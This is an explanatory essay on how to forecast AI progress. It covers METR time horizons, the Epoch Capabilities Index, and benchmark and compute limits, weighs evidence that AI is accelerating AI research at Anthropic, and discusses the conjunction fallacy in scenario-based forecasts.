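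Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. Going from 16 to 167 takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months with a four-month doubling time and 24 months with a seven-month one, so the date is around May 2027 or March 2028. The table also uses the two ends of METR's interval:

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
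|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |

The original seven-month doubling trend had pointed to 2030. Most of the change comes from faster doubling since 2024, so the forecast depends on whether that pace continues.

It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people. METR (2026) pointed out in January that none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a human. The test therefore couldn't show whether an AI with a very long horizon could do a whole job alone or would need as much feedback from a manager as an employee does.

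### What the time horizon leaves out

Reliability is the most obvious omission. Some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 very varied and almost error-free tasks in each band of task lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI would score only 98%.

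Real work is also messier than the tests. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, and a program can check the answer. But METR's *Notes* describe a study of code that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, in which the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The agents might have done better with feedback from a reviewer, which human programmers normally get.

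METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, so long horizons in coding are weak evidence that AI can run a research programme.

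Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, screen use would be about two years behind software. Physical work is further behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee.

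### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

Small choices in the analysis can change a model's horizon by hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) tried many variations of the analysis for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. In one, an analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's results but lowered its horizon to nine hours, because its failures on a few very easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the 50% point out to longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

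The human times are uncertain too. METR calculated that, in about 80% of cases, a single person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length and an estimate is within a factor of four. In the January test, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

These errors affect the trend much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times could more than double or halve a model's horizon, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, they still double at the same rate.

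An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, METR might have given the harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

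This could explain part of the acceleration in 2024. The best models crossed the easy stretch between May 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

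No single test can compare the models of 2022 with those of 2026, because a test that was hard enough for the old models is too easy for the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining many tests. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the numbers that best fit all the scores at once. It can put every model on one scale because some models took both an easy test and a harder one.

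Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readers can instead compare how many points the best score gains each year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit used one trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

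Several other accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well, so the data don't show whether AI progress sped up once to a new steady pace or is still speeding up.

The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained models much for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both, so companies can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

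Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which in the spring showed about six months of progress in two with Mythos Preview. From this, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model should have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, but METR later measured 3.1 hours. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which draws on the ECI, ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

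### Saturation, contamination and changing tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that further progress no longer shows. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Forecasters who look only at a saturated test may think that AI has stalled.

Contamination makes scores too high when test questions or answers get into the training data, because a model can then remember an answer instead of working it out. Sarma and colleagues found documented cases across widely used tests. Even public information about a test's topics may distort a result. *How to game the METR plot* objected that METR's test had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which the best models of 2025 had reached, and that the tasks' topics were public, so a company could train for them, even by accident. A commenter replied that the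 conclusion also rested on six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data.

METR keeps most of its tasks private, and most models have similar 50% horizons whether or not the public tasks are included. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks. The difference came from a few optimisation problems, which the model is unusually good at.

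Scores can also change when the testing software changes. When METR retested the same models on the same tasks with new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Neither change is large compared with METR's margins of error, but readers might easily have mistaken either for a change in the model's ability.

In August 2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts. Fabricio Costa had planned to make a forecast by relating the computing power used in training to ability, but found that the data didn't support one. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Companies had mostly stopped publishing enough about their closed models to estimate compute, and METR had no time horizons for the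 35 systems with downloadable weights.

METR also supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%). If its tasks favour AI in some way, that bias affects all 52, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as 52 separate confirmations.

Costa then compared the seven systems that METR had measured with both its old and new tests. One doubling on the old test corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a forecaster who switched tests would see a seven-month doubling time shrink to 5.8 months even if AI was progressing at the same rate. With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to about 1.4. Costa chose the 62 systems for the study, so the percentages don't describe all AI models. He wants forecasters to say which version of a test they used and how they joined it to earlier ones.

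The same caution applies to METR's November results. Readers can infer little about the pace of progress from the rise from 16 hours in March to a 40-hour week in November. The rise is only 1.3 doublings, which looks like a slowdown, but the March figure was a minimum with a very wide interval, and METR had added much longer tasks in between.

### Computing power, money, electricity and data

A trend can continue only as long as its causes do. Training compute has grown about three to four times a year. The price of computing used to fall by around 30% a year, so quadrupling compute in a year meant multiplying spending by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion on training in 2026 (an invented figure) would spend about $615 billion in 2030 and $1.7 trillion in 2031. Companies will probably have to slow their spending growth around then, unless AI is earning enormous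 sums.

So far, revenue has kept up. Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had sales of about $100 billion a year, which suggests that the growth continued into the summer.

Investors can provide money in weeks, but a chip factory or a new power supply takes years to build. When demand for computing grows faster than supply, the price of existing computing should rise. In early 2026, rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in four months, the first sharp increase after years of decline. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost around $2 an hour to rent. Todd reads rising prices as a possible sign that AI is becoming more valuable. But they also mean that each dollar buys less training, so the same increase can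 support a forecast of either faster or slower progress.

For the newest models, outsiders can't check how much computing power went into training. Costa found no estimate for any of the closed models from 2026 in his sample. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd thought it might be about five times larger. In that case, much of its improvement may have come from one unusually large increase in training, which Anthropic couldn't repeat every few months.

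*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, gave another reason to expect a slowdown. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds. Reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute at first, so companies could scale it up very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, the compute spent on it can't grow much faster than total training compute. The post's best guess was that the doubling time would start lengthening in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November doesn't show a slowdown yet, but there is still a year left to test the prediction.

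Slower growth in computing power could also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because some new methods work only in very large training runs, as Davidson points out.

Data may limit some abilities more than others. Companies once worried mainly about running out of human writing. Reinforcement learning eases that shortage, because models can produce their own attempts at a problem and train on the results. But those attempts have to be easy to check. Suitable tasks are plentiful in programming and mathematics but much rarer in management or in choosing research questions.

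### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is as capable as its test scores suggest, people should be making more discoveries with it. METR, in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), collected public records up to August and looked for a change of pace around the beginning of the year. The clearest change was in computer security, where people had found many more vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker might exploit:

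| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

These counts overstate the practical effect of the change. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, most of the flaws credited to AI were minor. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. That gap may narrow, since attackers sometimes exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery.

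METR thought mathematics had probably sped up, though this was harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 papers in combinatorics in July, up from 377 in January. But more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that research papers didn't seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before.

Lists of famous problems are better evidence of importance, but they are too short to show a rate of progress. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude disproved in three or more dimensions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It was only the second Millennium problem to be solved since the list appeared in 2000, so it can't establish a trend, but it does show that AI can contribute to major problems.

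The third area was optimisation, which means making programs faster or more efficient. METR examined seven public records and found no clear acceleration up to August. The chess program Stockfish was still improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year. AI had made five contributions to a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but they accounted for little of the overall progress.

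METR found this puzzling, because AI had improved the best known results on several individual problems. Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, since a computer can time a program as easily as it can check a proof. Security may have moved faster partly because companies spent heavily on finding flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of AI use for that work.

Secrecy is another possible explanation, and the most important one for forecasts. A company that finds a cheaper way to train AI has good reason not to publish it. Google DeepMind did report in 2025 that its AI had sped up one part of its Gemini models' training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Such discoveries are the most directly relevant to how fast AI will improve, but only people inside the companies can count them.

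## Weighing evidence that AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research, better models will arrive sooner and help even more, and forecasts that extend past trends will underestimate progress. Forecasts of extremely capable AI by 2027 or 2028 depend heavily on this feedback loop. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, in some economic models the loop could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

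The 3.6-month doubling time of METR's time horizon already includes whatever help AI gave researchers in 2026, so a forecaster who extends that trend and then moves the forecast date earlier because of that help counts it twice. Only additional help in the future would justify a steeper curve.

### Three kinds of speed-up

When someone at an AI company says that AI has made them twice as fast, they could mean any of these:

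- **Uplift on a task.** People do one kind of work, such as coding, twice as fast with AI as without it.
- **Uplift in research labour.** People do all of their research work twice as fast, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try.
- **Acceleration.** The company's AI is improving twice as fast as it did in some earlier period.

Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less. If researchers spend 40% of their time coding and an AI doubles their coding speed, a day's work takes 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8 of a day, so the uplift in research labour is 1/0.8 = 1.25x.

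Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and coding faster doesn't give them more chips. In a simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, 1.25x the labour gives √1.25 ≈ 1.12x the pace.

Better algorithms are only part of the reason AI improves, because companies also train larger models. If algorithms account for half of the improvement, the acceleration is 1 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 1.06x. The same calculation gives these results for larger speed-ups:

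| Effect of AI | Research labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is 2x as fast | 1.25x | 1.12x | 1.06x |
| All research work is 2x as fast | 2x | 1.41x | 1.21x |
| All research work is 9x as fast | 9x | 3x | 2x |

A company whose programmers work twice as fast may be improving its AI only 6% faster. If a company's AI is improving twice as fast, either AI has sped up the company's researchers enormously or something else has contributed.

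### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR study its internal records from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

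METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try the unreleased models themselves or ask to. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

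| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. The data may understate how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own figures the better guide. METR could not rule out either explanation.

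The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Outsiders would have struggled to find the acceleration, because the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump.

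All of these figures describe well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how well they carry over to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026. On the 1.9x estimate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues calculated.

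Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration over the next year, but without the redacted evidence, readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

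There are some reasons to give METR that trust. It takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged, too, that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

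Outside access also revealed information that Anthropic had softened. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just under 2x and called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "about 2x" would have been a fairer summary.

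### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result to estimate the uplift in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

The calculation follows the table above from right to left. For AI to improve twice as fast through better algorithms alone, algorithmic progress would have to speed up perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Labour is only one of two inputs to algorithmic progress, so its uplift has to be the square of that speedup, between 4x and 9x.

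That would be enough to start the acceleration but not to sustain it. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so each new improvement takes more work. Before AI was much help, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more compute. Hiring hasn't sped up, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate. Cotra estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the uplift would need to reach roughly 10x by November.

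A 10x uplift is like everyone at Anthropic having ten working days for each day that passes outside the company. This is much more than giving each researcher nine assistants, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

If each generation of AI speeds up AI research more than the last, the acceleration could compound. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra called that extrapolation naive, but considered METR's result the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

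The 10x figure was calculated, not measured, and it depends on the 2x being right, on AI having caused most of it, and on experimental compute having grown no faster than before. Cotra found some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who said the latest models made them about 12 times as fast. Karthik Tadepalli also used that figure in an article explaining METR's findings, but later came to think it was far too high.

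### Felt speed and measured speed

The 12x figure came from Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to report how much the newest model had sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple invites large answers, because people who would report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

People also tend to remember the tasks where AI helped most. Tadepalli wrote the article on METR's findings in eight hours instead of a working week, but the rest of his work had not become five times faster.

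*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) compared how much programmers thought AI sped up their work with its measured effect. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

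The programmers perceived an uplift of 1.25x, but their actual uplift was 0.84x, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate by the same factor, 12x becomes 8x, which is still very large. The experiment is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't show how large the error is in any other case.

The tools have also changed a lot since then. In February, METR (2026) reported data from a follow-up study that used the tools of late 2025. Programmers who had taken part in the first study finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true effect was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment gets harder to repeat as AI improves, because the programmers who gain most from AI are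 the least willing to work without it.

In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as polishing a chart, and these add little value. METR tentatively doubted even the value figures. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) also gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its risk report, because of the small sample, the wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers.

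Counts of code don't rely on memory, but they can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure, and each put the uplift for researchers above 2x. These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most code, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

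Tadepalli's main argument against a very large uplift is about what people would give up for it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* provides the definition Tadepalli uses, in which a 4x uplift means that a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have no AI and employees who did four hours' work in every hour.

Tadepalli tested a 7x uplift, which he had earlier found sufficient to explain most of the acceleration. He used a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A company with a 7x uplift should be willing to lose 91% of its experimental compute to keep its AI, because

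7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 ≈ 1.

It should also prefer to lose 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubted that anyone at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Putting the 30% compute figure into the same formula gives an uplift of only about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by about 10–12%.

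That comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the uplift over having no AI must be larger. But METR also measured acceleration from a period when researchers had some AI help, so the comparison is fairer than it first appears. A more serious problem is that people may not be able to answer such questions well. A researcher who has never lost 30% of their compute may have little idea how much that would hurt their work. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is slightly above 1.3x.

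The evidence therefore supports the objection to the 12x figure, but the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3x to several times that.

### Compute for experiments

If researchers are not ten times as fast, something else must explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without help from AI.

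Anthropic would also have had a good reason to expand its experimental compute, because each additional chip is more useful when researchers produce ideas faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumed that a sensible company would expand experimental compute in proportion to its researchers' uplift. Under the formula's exponents, labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, AI's direct share of the acceleration is 0.55 × 80% = 44%.

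The weak point is the assumption that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much a company buys. Chips are scarce, so a company that wants more for experiments has to take them from training or from paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by a language model, reports Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute.

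Public spending figures can't settle whether AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But that total includes training and serving customers. A planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety might have helped, but Anthropic dropped it during METR's visit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow.

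The published evidence does least to answer this objection, which could also resolve much of the conflict between METR's estimate and the productivity data. In Cotra's model, labour and experimental compute multiply, so if compute grew to twice its trend, the labour uplift needed to start the acceleration would halve, from 4–9x to 2–4.5x. Kwa's calculation and some of the surveys are compatible with the lower part of that range.

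Whether the acceleration came from smarter AI or from more compute affects what happens next, even if AI can be credited with both because it was the reason Anthropic bought the compute. AI can improve without anyone building a factory, while experimental compute depends on chips, money and electricity. A forecaster who attributes the whole acceleration to smarter AI will expect it to compound faster than it can if half of it came from buying more chips.

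### Google DeepMind's recovery

If AI help were determining which companies lead, those with the best internal models should be moving further ahead of the rest. Many observers thought this was happening in the first half of 2026, and Tadepalli had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a serious rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. Since then, DeepMind's new Gemini models have done very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI help is not yet critical to progress, particularly because DeepMind's published results on research automation resemble OpenAI's more than METR's account of Anthropic.

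This is the weakest objection. DeepMind may have had better internal models than outsiders assumed, or it may have caught up by using more compute or copying others' ideas. As Tadepalli acknowledges, a company's public models can also gain ground while its private models remain behind. DeepMind's recovery counts against any company already having an unbeatable lead, but METR's estimate doesn't depend on such a lead.

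### What AI can do unaided

The parts of research that AI can already do alone may be a better guide to the next year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimated that the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

Agents' success varied greatly by task type. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

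Doubling the success rate can matter a lot to the person delegating the work. Suppose a three-hour task takes half an hour to explain and check, and the researcher does it alone if the AI fails. At 23% success, the researcher spends 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours on average, hardly less than without AI. At 46%, the average is 2.1 hours, an uplift of 1.4x on that task. The real benefit depends on how quickly people can spot a failure.

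These results are also a useful check on METR's latest tests, in which the best models had a 50% time horizon of around a working week. OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on real research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a horizon more than ten times shorter. The comparison is rough because the models were not all the same and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress.

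AI help is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000. Some of the computing power this took could have been used for experiments instead.

OpenAI has been fairly cautious about what its measurements mean. In an earlier post, from September, it said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI expected overall progress to increase less than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

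METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

All of this is consistent with a 2x acceleration. An AI with no good ideas of its own can still help a great deal by turning people's ideas into working experiments within hours. But once AI does nearly all of that work, further gains have to come from choosing better experiments, and there is much less evidence that AI can do that. A forecaster who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is assuming that AI will also quickly get better at choosing experiments.

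### From AI research to other fields

Tadepalli's remaining objection would stand even if METR were right about everything, because METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, while Lifland and colleagues also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In their model, such AI is a further stage of the same research. People with long timelines often dispute that step because, like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think the data AI needs in other fields will be slow to collect.

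Automated researchers might find ways for AI to learn from much less data, which would weaken this objection. METR's assessment provides no evidence about whether they will, because its measurements come from well-specified tasks where success is easy to check.

The assessment should therefore change the two forecasts by different amounts. Suppose someone gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, if it did, gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 40% chance of following by the same date. Their overall chance for the second milestone was 12%. If METR's findings persuade them to raise the first figure to 60%, that overall chance rises to 24%. To go higher, they would need evidence that skill at AI research carries over to other work.

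## Allowing for the persuasive effect of detail

A scenario turns probabilities like these into scenes, with spies, stolen software and a worried president. People find an outcome easier to believe when they can picture how it would happen, but every event added to a story makes the whole less likely to come true.

This follows from a basic rule of probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

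For example, "a company automates AI research in 2027 and China steals the result" can't be more likely than "a company automates AI research in 2027", because every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one.

The chance that a whole story happens falls quickly as steps are added. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% each, it is about 11%. A reader could check each step and find it likely, even though the whole story probably won't happen.

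### The forecasters in Istanbul

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often break this rule, and they called the error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The great majority rated "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly.

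A plausible cause has a similar effect. The researchers told 115 students that a survey had picked a Mr F. at random, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the age was that of an unrelated Mr G. instead, only 29% made the mistake.

Stating a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Other students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might find by likelihood. Among those given the possibility that he had "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking", half ranked it above his being a drug addict. Only 23% did so when the statement gave no motive, even though it then covered killings for any motive.

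The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

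The researchers found the same pattern with two other pairs of events. They put the flood question to students and the oil question to the forecasters:

| Outcome in 1983 | Cause in the longer version | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people | Californian earthquake | 2.2% | 3.1% |
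| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

(The flood question without a cause covered the whole of North America.)

Tversky and Kahneman thought people first estimate how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland could well have led to a diplomatic break, so this estimate is fairly high. People then don't lower it enough to account for the small chance of an invasion.

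Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Most people read scenarios the same way, since a minister who reads *AI 2027* doesn't also get a one-line version to compare it with. The two groups' answers can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer to the truth. The second group may have overrated the story, or the first may have underrated a diplomatic break because they hadn't thought of Poland.

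The problems were also designed to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary life. Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many of these errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. The 1983 experiments partly support this. When the researchers asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

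Confusion about the word "probability" can't explain all the errors. In another test, students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they chose came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. But its larger share of green made it look more like what the die would produce.

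### Imagining an election result

In these experiments the longer description supplied a cause, a motive or a better fit. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether picturing an event is enough to make people think it more likely. Earlier studies had asked people to explain how an event might happen, and the explanation could have given them reasons to expect it.

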